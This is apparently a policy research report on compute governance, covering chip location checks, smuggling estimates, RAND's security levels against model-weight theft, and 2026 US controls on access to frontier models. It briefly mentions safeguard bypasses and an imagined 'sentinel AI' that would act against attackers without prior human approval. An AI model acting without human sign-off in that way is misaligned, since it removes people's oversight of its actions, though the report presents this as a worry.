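Location verification would reduce that dependence on owners' honesty. CNAS proposed software that lets a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to equip controlled chips with a way to verify their location. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* reports that members of the House's China committee have also sought stronger tracking of chips in foreign data centres.

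One method measures how quickly a chip replies to a trusted server. The server sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has. No signal travels faster than light, so

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 kilometres of it, and mainland China is much further away. Delaying the reply only makes a chip seem more distant. A dummy server could not produce the right signature, and changing the sticker on a real server would make no difference.

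The method has gaps. Someone who extracted the secret key could put it in another device near the server. A chip that stops replying might be in China, but it might also be broken, switched off or in a secure facility with no internet connection. The check also cannot show who is using a chip, so it would not detect Chinese companies that rent computing power in Malaysia. It would mainly help inspectors identify which missing chips to ask about and who had bought them.

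Cost is the easiest objection to answer if the checks use features that chips already have. Someone would still have to run the servers and investigate false alarms, but there would be no need for a new security component, which would take years to design and would not help with chips already in use. CNAS suggested making regular proof of location a condition of an export licence, which the bureau could do without a new law.

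Privacy is a harder problem, because a cloud company may not want Nvidia or the American government to know where all its machines are. A well-designed location check can confirm that a chip is within a certain distance of a server without revealing the chip's exact address or what it is computing. But the check would still create a record that a government or a hacker might want, and buyers would have to trust whoever kept it.

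Buyers may also fear that a system for locating chips could be used to disable them. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had secret access points or kill switches, and argued that hackers could exploit such features. Reporting a chip's location does not require the power to shut it down, but a foreign buyer cannot easily confirm that the software does only what its maker claims, so independent experts would need to examine it.

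Nvidia has since weakened the argument that location checks are impractical. Huang told the Senate that the company had developed and deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reports that Nvidia will make tracking mandatory for some foreign customers. If Nvidia runs the system, though, the government will still depend on the company to report suspicious results about its own customers.

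### How much smuggling would cancel the controls?

Enforcement does not have to stop every chip. According to Epoch AI, about 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States. ChinaTalk cites a world total of about 20 million H100 equivalents, so the American share would be about 14.4 million. The table combines these figures with China's 1.2 million from legal and domestic sources. The last column shows the follower's lag, calculated with the formula from the previous section and assuming that training runs grow fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold.

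| Smuggled through 2025 (H100 equivalents) | American advantage in compute | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 times | 11 months |
| 290,000 | 9.7 times | 10 months |
| 660,000 | 7.7 times | 9 months |
| 1.6 million | 5.1 times | 7 months |
| 13.2 million | None | None |

On these assumptions, smuggling had shortened China's lag by about two months at the central estimate and four at the top of the range. Smugglers would have needed to move twenty times as many chips as the central estimate to bring China level with the United States. These figures are rough because they treat each country's chips as one pool, while smuggled chips often arrive in small batches that are harder to combine for a large training run.

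However, the controls could fail even if China did not catch up. They would have no effect on China's total compute if it ended up with as many chips as it would have bought without them. In 2023 Nvidia said that China and other restricted destinations had provided 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. If China would otherwise have obtained a fifth of the world's AI compute, it would have had about 4 million H100 equivalents. For China to reach that total under the controls, smugglers would have had to supply 2.8 million, more than four times the central estimate and well above the top of Epoch AI's range.

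Smuggling alone therefore probably did not cancel out the effect of the controls. Smuggling and renting together might have come close to doing so, since the top of ChinaTalk's range for all the compute available to China is 4.8 million. Licensed sales could matter as much as either. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 had nearly as much computing power as the central estimate for all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025.

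If the aim is to stop a particular capability from spreading, far fewer smuggled chips are enough to cause failure. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, and Epoch AI lists 1,776 H100s in the Hao Global case alone. The number needed falls as training gets cheaper. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how this would affect international agreements that limit AI training. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden cluster with nearly that many H100s could complete V3's 2.788 million chip-hours of training in less than two weeks.

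Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searching for hidden chips will stop working before tracking new ones does. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could track each new one from the factory, even if a developer needs only a few. They would need another way to find chips already in circulation. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's records, researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. They attributed another 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

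## Protecting model weights and restricting access to finished models

A country that cannot get enough chips to train a frontier model could steal a finished model instead. Barnett notes that training may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, while a few chips can run the finished model. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary storage drive. A thief who copies a closed model's weights therefore skips training, which is the most expensive step and the one that chip controls make hardest.

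### What a thief gains and still lacks

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is the fullest public study of weight theft. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only enough compute to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. RAND cited a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4 and estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, the money spent on training would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The thief could also use the model without its developer's safeguards or monitoring.

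Frontier training runs cost more each year, so stealing the newest model saves a thief more money than it used to. But stolen weights lose value quickly once cheaper training lets other developers reproduce the model. If the cost of a given capability falls 4.24-fold a year, as in the slower version of the earlier worked example, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $24 million to match a year later and less than $6 million a year after that.

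A country short of chips would still lack the computing power to use a stolen model widely. The developer would also go on to build its next model, so to keep up, the thief would have to steal again or learn how the developer builds its models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that this know-how is harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents, experiments and people's memories. An employee can give some of it away in a short conversation.

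This limit may not last. Barnett warns that just running a model able to automate AI research could produce rapid algorithmic progress, so anyone who stole it might also get help building its successor.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It listed 38 ways to attack a company's weights, including software flaws, stolen passwords, bribery, break-ins and compromised suppliers. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them. RAND then divided attackers into five classes and defined a security level (SL) for each.

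| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main change from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Modern software and basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Good industry practice everywhere, with weights kept only on monitored servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Tight limits on who can reach the weights and how, with two independent layers of security |
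| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable states, which can each run more than 100 a year | Critical protections built into hardware, with four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that those states treat as top priorities | Weights kept on an isolated network except when serving users, with eight layers |

A company cannot make up for a weakness in one area by spending more in another. Even excellent software security will not stop an employee who takes a bribe, and an attacker can avoid all the protection around one copy of the weights by stealing a forgotten second copy. RAND judged that eight of the 38 attack methods were probably beyond the three weaker classes of attacker but available to states. A company that prepares only for criminals may therefore never have considered these eight.

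The size of the weights helps defenders. If a company limits how fast data can leave the system that holds them, then

copying time = size of the weights ÷ permitted transfer rate

If outbound transfers are limited to one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte of weights takes about eleven and a half days, which gives the security team time to notice. A model a tenth of the size would take little more than a day, so this defence weakens as developers fit the same ability into smaller models. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others expected them to fail and to get in the way of legitimate work.

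The experts mostly agreed about the first two levels but much less about the top two. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that anything could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Two years later, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first revision of detailed requirements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a US presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directed defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI.

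### What companies say about their own security

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced stronger security meant to stop criminals and other non-state groups from stealing the weights, but it did not promise to stop a state that specifically targeted the company. Its stated aim was therefore close to RAND's SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework cites RAND's levels and recommends higher ones for models that could automate AI research. Outsiders cannot tell from a recommended level which level a company has reached.

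Outside testing of how models respond to users has been more open than outside testing of how companies guard weights. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, AISI and several private groups helped test that model's safeguards for thousands of hours, and that none found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of requests. But even good safeguards do not protect a model once someone has copied its weights.

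RAND accepted that companies cannot responsibly publish everything about their defences, but it wanted them to use shared security levels so that governments could still judge whether those defences were adequate. The need is real, since RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time. It cited reports about Meta's first Llama model and a model from the French company Mistral.

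### The export control on weights

The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 contained the first American export control on model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations, the threshold in the 2023 executive order. The control did not apply to open-weight models, which anyone could already download, or to closed models less capable than the best open ones.

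The trigger combined a fixed amount of compute with a comparison to open models, which moved as those models improved. The fixed amount had the usual weakness of compute thresholds, but the comparison handled diffusion better. If open models stayed about four months behind the frontier, the lag Epoch AI measured in early 2026, a typical frontier model would have become free to export after about four months, when controlling it no longer achieved much.

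Companies never had to comply with the framework, because the Trump administration dropped it. In any case, a licence requirement mainly affects companies that want to install their models on foreign servers, and does not stop anyone from stealing the weights.

### From weights to access

The next American controls, in June 2026, dealt with access to finished models. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials and developers would choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure could use the model to strengthen their defences. The order explicitly did not authorise mandatory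 licensing.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

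RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) reports that the order followed a warning from Amazon about a way to bypass the models' safeguards, which made the White House worry about China's access. Anthropic said that the demonstration it reviewed revealed only a few simple, previously known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with a transparent and fair process. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish its evidence.

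On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, contrary to its position on remote access since 2009. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer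 with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In July the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

OpenAI avoided a similar order by agreeing to limit a release. On 26 June, at the government's request, it offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying such a process should not become the long-term default. The government cleared a broad launch by 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

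The administration finished the voluntary framework around the start of August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued to see the text (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On 30 October officials replied that all 30 records they had found were exempt from disclosure. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that these include a seven-page document dated 31 July, which appears to be the framework.

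Critics with different politics doubt that the system is voluntary. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that no developer can feel free to refuse a request after what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls the result a de facto licensing system. OpenAI's limited release is consistent with this view, though the company may also have shared the government's concerns.

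### Capability instead of compute

None of these measures depends on how many operations a developer used in training. Under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as covered frontier models, based on classified tests of the models' hacking abilities. The letter to Anthropic named particular models, and the request to OpenAI concerned a single release.

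Unlike a compute threshold, a test of a model's abilities still works when a better method produces the same hacking skill with a hundredth of the compute. Keeping the tests secret also makes it harder for developers to train their models to beat them.

Nobody can run the order's tests, or any other test for dangerous abilities, until the model exists. The order's tests also cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service adds that the framework could miss dangerous models if developers refuse to take part, if officials define the covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

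The letter to Anthropic looks less like a capability rule. The demonstration showed officials that a safeguard could fail. If Anthropic is right that other public models could find the same flaws, its models' ability to find them was not unusual. Mayer Brown finds support in the public record for the fear that foreign military intelligence services might use the models, given the models' reported offensive abilities. But a consistent capability rule would have applied to every model that could do the same things. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

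Compute still matters indirectly. Officials can negotiate over individual releases because only a few American companies can afford to train frontier models and those companies keep the weights on servers they control. Negotiation would not work with hundreds of developers, or with a developer in Beijing that had already published its weights.

### How much time secrecy buys

Suppose a company prevents a theft. The time this buys is

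time gained = date when the attacker could get an equal model anyway − date of the prevented theft

Kimi K3, for example, gave the public the same ability to attack a simulated network as Claude Mythos Preview about sixteen weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Someone who stole Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement would have had a head start of about sixteen weeks, and someone who stole it two months earlier would have had about 25 weeks. Security therefore matters most before release, when a company's best model may be well ahead of anything the public knows about. The head start could also be longer, since Barry's broader measure of hacking skill put open models six to seven months behind.

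SL3 should stop criminals and terrorists from stealing model weights in most cases, leaving them to wait for an open model. The delay is useful if defenders spend it repairing software. It could be much longer for an ability that no developer is willing to release openly. If countries kept to the agreement that Hendrycks and colleagues propose on expert virologist models, stealing a closed model would be one of the few remaining ways to get such a model, and weight security would delay criminals and terrorists by years instead of months.

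Weight security is more valuable against China, but less reliable. China has the chips and engineers to make good use of a stolen model, and its companies are close enough to the frontier to learn from one. But China is also among the states most able to carry out the operations that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop. RAND cites a statement by the FBI's director implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers. If Chinese companies are 6 to 18 months behind, as DeepSeek's founder has said, a single successful theft could remove roughly that lead, but only until the American company's next model.

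Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, which RAND lists as a method of attack. Restricting access can reduce distillation, because rivals need to collect the model's answers to do it. The Chinese developers accused of distilling American models publish much of their work, so restricting access might also slow the best open models, though nobody knows by how much. But a company that sells a model to millions of people cannot easily keep its rivals from using it.

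The June controls probably gained little time. They lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available throughout. The executive order makes better use of a delay by giving selected defenders access first. Thirty days of government testing is short compared with six months, but the defenders' head start continues until attackers can get a similar model. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. These organisations are among those that need the most time, but the Congressional Research Service points out that the order provided no new money.

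A short delay matters more if the model could cause irreversible harm, because a company cannot regain control of stolen weights the way it can replace a stolen password.

### Costs to research and openness

Tighter security slows research. Some of RAND's experts thought that a company would have to limit access to a few dozen people or fewer to secure its weights. Others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. Researchers often need to examine or modify a model's weights, including to study its safety, and every extra approval makes that harder. RAND would partially solve this by letting people work with the weights through restricted software that prevents them from copying the whole file. At SL5, the company would also have to put security ahead of keeping its service running, which few commercial developers would accept willingly.

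Rules based on nationality create a different problem because frontier companies employ many foreign researchers. The June letter barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from using the models they had helped build. If the government regularly imposed such bans, some of these researchers might take their knowledge to a rival country, where no security level could protect it. RANE also warns that limits on American releases could slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

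Secret rules are open to abuse as well as error. The Center for American Progress notes that an administration could give early access to its political allies or delay a company it disliked, and the public might never find out. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, but it wants Congress to provide a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Disclosing the exact tests, however, could help developers train models to pass them.

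The NTIA, a US government agency that studied open models, observed that publishing weights lets users such as hospitals and banks protect their data, but makes misuse harder to monitor. Keeping weights secret avoids that risk but also removes the benefit. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says the administration largely left open-source developers out when it previewed its framework to companies. These developers especially need to know the rules before release, because they cannot withdraw a model afterward the way Anthropic did in June.

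## How research agendas changed, and why

Early proposals for compute governance assumed that advanced AI would need specialised chips, which can be up to a thousand times more efficient than ordinary processors. In 2019, Anshumali Shrivastava's laboratory at Rice University challenged this assumption. Only a few units in a neural network respond to any given input, so the researchers wrote software that predicted which ones would and skipped the rest. With this software, ordinary processors with 44 cores trained one network 3.5 times faster than an Nvidia V100.

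If this had worked for every kind of model, controls on AI chips would not have covered a large second-hand market in ordinary processors. But few developers adopted the method, while the transformer spread to almost every area of AI within about three years. Frontier training still needed specialised chips, and the remaining question was how long it would need so many.

### After the "compute governance era"

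80,000 Hours' *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, a June 2023 podcast interview, was an early attempt to work out what governments should do once limits on compute stop working. Heim was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute.

His own proposals were for the near term. He wanted a register of everyone with more than about 5,000 AI chips, and he wanted the authorities to be able to ask a cloud company to switch off a harmful system immediately. He thought fewer than 100 organisations, and probably fewer than 30, were using over 1,000 chips for months at a time. He now considered compute governance "not self-sufficient" and useful only in combination with other policies, though he said people used to describe it as a complete solution.

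The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pressed Heim on falling costs. If the trends they discussed continued, in about seven years an individual with $100,000 might be able to train a model like GPT-4. Wiblin concluded that limits on compute might work for only "a five- or 10-year era". Heim replied that the compute used to train frontier models was growing faster than the compute needed for older abilities was falling, which might allow more time. Later estimates support Wiblin's worry. In the earlier worked example, the cost of a $100 million training run falls to $100,000 in 4.8 years if algorithms improve threefold a year. It takes 2.6 years if they improve tenfold a year, the rate that Anson Ho gave as his best guess in 2026.

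Wiblin saw few options after that. Governments could restrict hardware much more severely, keep it all in monitored places, or accept that everyone would have these models. Heim thought no policy could be expected to stop access forever, and he hoped defenders would have better models than attackers. Wiblin imagined "sentinel AIs" that monitored the internet and stopped attacks faster than any person could react. This frightened him because people would have to let such systems act against others without prior approval. Heim agreed that society was not prepared and said many of the questions had no answers yet.

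### The lists of 2024

Eight months later, Sastry, Heim and colleagues ended their paper with eight research directions. The first was "Policy implications of increased compute efficiency". They suggested that controls on compute might determine "not whether but when" a capability became available. They therefore asked how society could use the extra time, and whether the capabilities that spread would help attackers or defenders more.

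The other seven covered:

- verifying what chips a country or company has and how it uses them
- companies moving to places with weaker rules
- countries caught between rival powers
- incentives for cloud companies to behave responsibly
- how far training runs can keep growing
- trials of compute policies
- the trade-off between security and privacy

Smuggling came up only as an example, in a question about detecting black-market chips in smaller countries. The question about growth included a projection that, if past trends continued, training one leading model in 2032 would cost about 2.2% of American GDP, roughly the yearly cost of the Apollo programme.

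*AI governance and strategy* (Barnard and Robertson, 2024) listed compute governance as one heading among several, including misuse, China, information security and the testing of models. In July 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) covered the technical problems in more detail. It listed eight for compute, including how to verify where a chip is, verify what it is computing, build hardware that resists tampering, and enforce limits on that hardware's use. It placed the prevention of model theft under models instead of compute.

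Reuel and colleagues left out the use of AI to defend against harm from AI, the part of the problem that had most troubled Wiblin. They excluded it, along with several other subjects, because their paper was about technical tools for governing AI, so the omission does not mean they thought the subject unimportant.

### The lists of 2025 and 2026

By May 2025, some researchers were asking whether compute governance would work at all. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) listed about 400 questions for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including "How viable is compute governance?" They wrote that much of AI governance research depended on the answer. The threats they listed included stolen weights, better algorithms, open models, training spread across many sites and new chip suppliers. They also asked whether smuggling would let China compete, and whether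 denying people chips makes them find better algorithms. The dispute over DeepSeek was also about the second question.

Barnett and Scher wrote separate sections on securing model weights and securing algorithmic secrets, and thought researchers had probably neglected algorithmic secrets more. They also wanted research on ways to control AI development that do not depend on chips, such as steering leading researchers towards safer projects, and said very little such work existed.

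Funders were interested in the chips themselves. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which closed in June 2025, offered between $2 million and $10 million for technology that could show where AI chips were or how people were using them. It asked for:

- location checks accurate to within about 100 to 500 kilometres
- licences without which a chip would slow down
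- limits on outgoing data, to make weights harder to steal
- enclosures that would reveal or resist tampering

The funder preferred devices and software that would work with existing Nvidia chips. It hoped these would deter countries that would cheat only if they thought nobody would notice, but it did not expect them to stop a country willing to break the rules openly.

The Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* proposed similar technology. Its mechanisms could also measure training compute, which the paper still considered an important though imperfect proxy for capability. In April 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published papers on verifying chip manufacturing and monitoring data flowing in and out of AI clusters. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* sought tools for finding security flaws, but also decentralised computing,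 which could make compute harder to oversee by spreading AI work among more owners.

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) listed the institute's main research areas as risk management at AI companies, models of possible threats, American policy, economics, the design of regulation and AI agents, but not compute. Compute remained part of other projects, including a forecast of how many models would cross various training-compute thresholds by 2028 and a study of inference. For 2026, the institute planned to expand into "AI resilience".

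This is weaker evidence of a loss of interest than it seems, because Lennart Heim, one of GovAI's leading compute researchers, had left. His Just Security author profile describes him as head of compute research at a RAND centre for technology and security policy. RAND and IAPS also kept working on the subject. IAPS had studied chip smuggling in 2023, and RAND followed its 2024 study of the theft of model weights with work on DeepSeek's chips and the misuse of small models.

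| Question | Lists of 2024 | Lists and plans of 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip location and smuggling | Black markets were an example in Sastry and colleagues; Reuel and colleagues listed chip location | Longview Philanthropy funded location checks; Barnett and Scher asked about smuggling |
| Inference | Not one of Sastry and colleagues' eight directions | Barnett and Scher and GovAI studied it |
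| Security of weights | Reuel and colleagues listed model theft | Barnett and Scher gave it a section; Longview Philanthropy funded limits on data transfer |
| Resilience | First in Sastry and colleagues; outside Reuel and colleagues' scope | A new area for GovAI; Barnett and Scher doubted that defences would be enough |
| Cloud companies as overseers | One of Sastry and colleagues' eight directions | Less prominent |
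| Verifying how people use chips | In both lists | Still a priority for Barnett and Scher, Longview Philanthropy and Oxford |

Part of the contrast comes from who wrote the lists and for what purpose. Barnett and Scher want the world to be able to halt AI development, which requires a great deal of verification. The two 2024 lists in the table are also not independent, since Heim helped write both.

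Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven included inspectors at data centres and seven included a register of chip locations, but only two included ways to detect illegal trade in chips. Only two asked cloud companies to check who their customers were. *Beyond Training* reports that in research on inference, computer scientists were proposing technical tools without saying how regulators would use them, while policy researchers were proposing duties without examining the tools.

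### Did cheaper training cause the change?

The chip controls began in October 2022, before the main papers on how cheaper training spreads capabilities, so falling training costs cannot explain them. The controls also created the need for research on smuggling by banning trade that had been legal. In the 2023 interview, Heim said that compute had first attracted a lot of attention because of the controls on China.

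Efficiency gains did not end the American reporting threshold either. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that contained it. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, so the revocation cannot have been a response to R1. The EU had access to the same evidence about training costs and kept its own threshold, and California and New York passed laws with new thresholds later that year. These decisions suggest that cheaper training was not enough to make governments give up on thresholds.

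Falling costs changed what many researchers expected compute policy to achieve. Sastry and colleagues, citing Pilz, Heim and Brown, suggested that controls delay the spread of an ability rather than stop it. Heim and his co-authors later wanted the EU's threshold to identify the most advanced models because tracking a fixed ability was becoming too difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten organised their whole analysis around the point at which each way of enforcing an agreement stops working as compute requirements fall.

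Cheaper training better explains the interest in resilience, while the rivalry between the United States and China better explains the interest in smuggling. If training kept getting cheaper without the rivalry, governments would still need to prepare for more people having dangerous abilities, but they would have much less reason to pay for chips that report their location. If the rivalry continued but training costs stopped falling, governments would want to track chips even more, because each chip they kept out of China would matter for longer.

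The growing focus on inference and weight security had several causes. Reasoning models such as o1 drew attention to inference, and rivalry with China increased it. Stealing weights became more tempting because frontier training runs grew more expensive, not cheaper, and rivalry gave a powerful state another reason to try it.

Politics also determined which ideas had an audience. Heim had noticed in 2023 that people readily accepted limits on China's compute but found similar rules at home strange. To support regulating a training run in advance, they had to believe that a model could be dangerous before anyone used it. By 2025 GovAI wanted more of its research to suit American policymakers. It was opening a fellowship in Washington and studying labour statistics, exports and the cost of data centres, partly to inform the administration's AI Action Plan.

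Longview Philanthropy's call shows how closely funding could follow policy. Longview justified its interest in limits on data transfer partly by saying that American export controls required them for model weights in some countries. That requirement came from the AI Diffusion Framework, which the administration said in May 2025 it would not enforce, while the call was still open. Although the framework never took full effect, researchers had worked on it too, and MIRI published its comments on it that same month.

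These ideas probably did not originate with funders. Longview Philanthropy's call relied on designs that researchers had already published, including some for location checks and chip licences. Longview also helped fund GovAI, which had no separate compute programme, so its support did not push everyone towards the same subject. Funding probably had more effect on which ideas became prototypes. In *Day 2 Opening Remarks*, Heim said technical AI governance had grown from a niche into a field with hundreds of people, and his examples of its work included comparisons of American and Chinese chip production.

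Judging by the sequence of events, efficiency therefore played a smaller role than research papers alone would suggest. Efficiency changed the reasons researchers gave for compute policies and the results they expected, but rivalry and existing policies had more influence over which compute problems governments and funders wanted solved.

### Did the shift leave other risks behind?

One criticism of these priorities is that keeping chips from China does not make American companies more careful. Barnett and Scher object both to light regulation of AI companies, which they call "extremely unsafe", and to an American government project to win the race. They think a government project would make misuse less likely, because fewer people would have access to the best models, but would leave a high risk of losing control of AI.

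Supporters of chip controls can answer that a lead over China gives American developers time to slow down. Barnett and Scher accept part of this argument, noting that with a large enough lead, American companies could pause and use the time to develop other solutions. They suggest keeping export controls tight as one way to concentrate AI development in the United States. But a lead helps only if companies or the government choose to use it for safety, and export controls do not require them to.

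Research on overseeing American developers also continued outside compute governance. GovAI's researchers studied how outsiders could check whether companies keep their safety promises, and criticised policies that let a company relax its safeguards because a competitor had released a similar model. They planned to help companies comply with the new laws in California, New York and the EU. This work examines what developers do rather than how many chips they have, so less interest in compute would not necessarily mean less interest in oversight. Some of it still depends on companies choosing to take advice.

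The other complaint concerns ordinary misuse. Toner objected that chip controls cannot stop someone with eight graphics chips in a basement, and better tracking of smuggled servers would not stop that person either. Heim gave a partial answer in 2023. He did not design compute policies for one type of risk, because taking chips away from a reckless group would reduce both deliberate misuse and accidents. Taking chips away works for groups that need many of them, but it does not help with people who download a finished model.

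GovAI has done more direct work on misuse. One of its researchers, Luca Righetti, estimated what would happen if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1%, which would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. The forecasters who reviewed the estimate reached similar central figures but were very uncertain. The institute planned to publish studies in 2026 on cybercrime, computer worms and attacks on power grids.

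GovAI therefore did study misuse, but research on how to adapt to it developed more slowly. Heim and a GovAI colleague helped write *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* in 2024, the same year that Sastry and colleagues put preparing for the spread of AI capabilities first on their list. GovAI named resilience as an area for expansion only in its plans for 2026.
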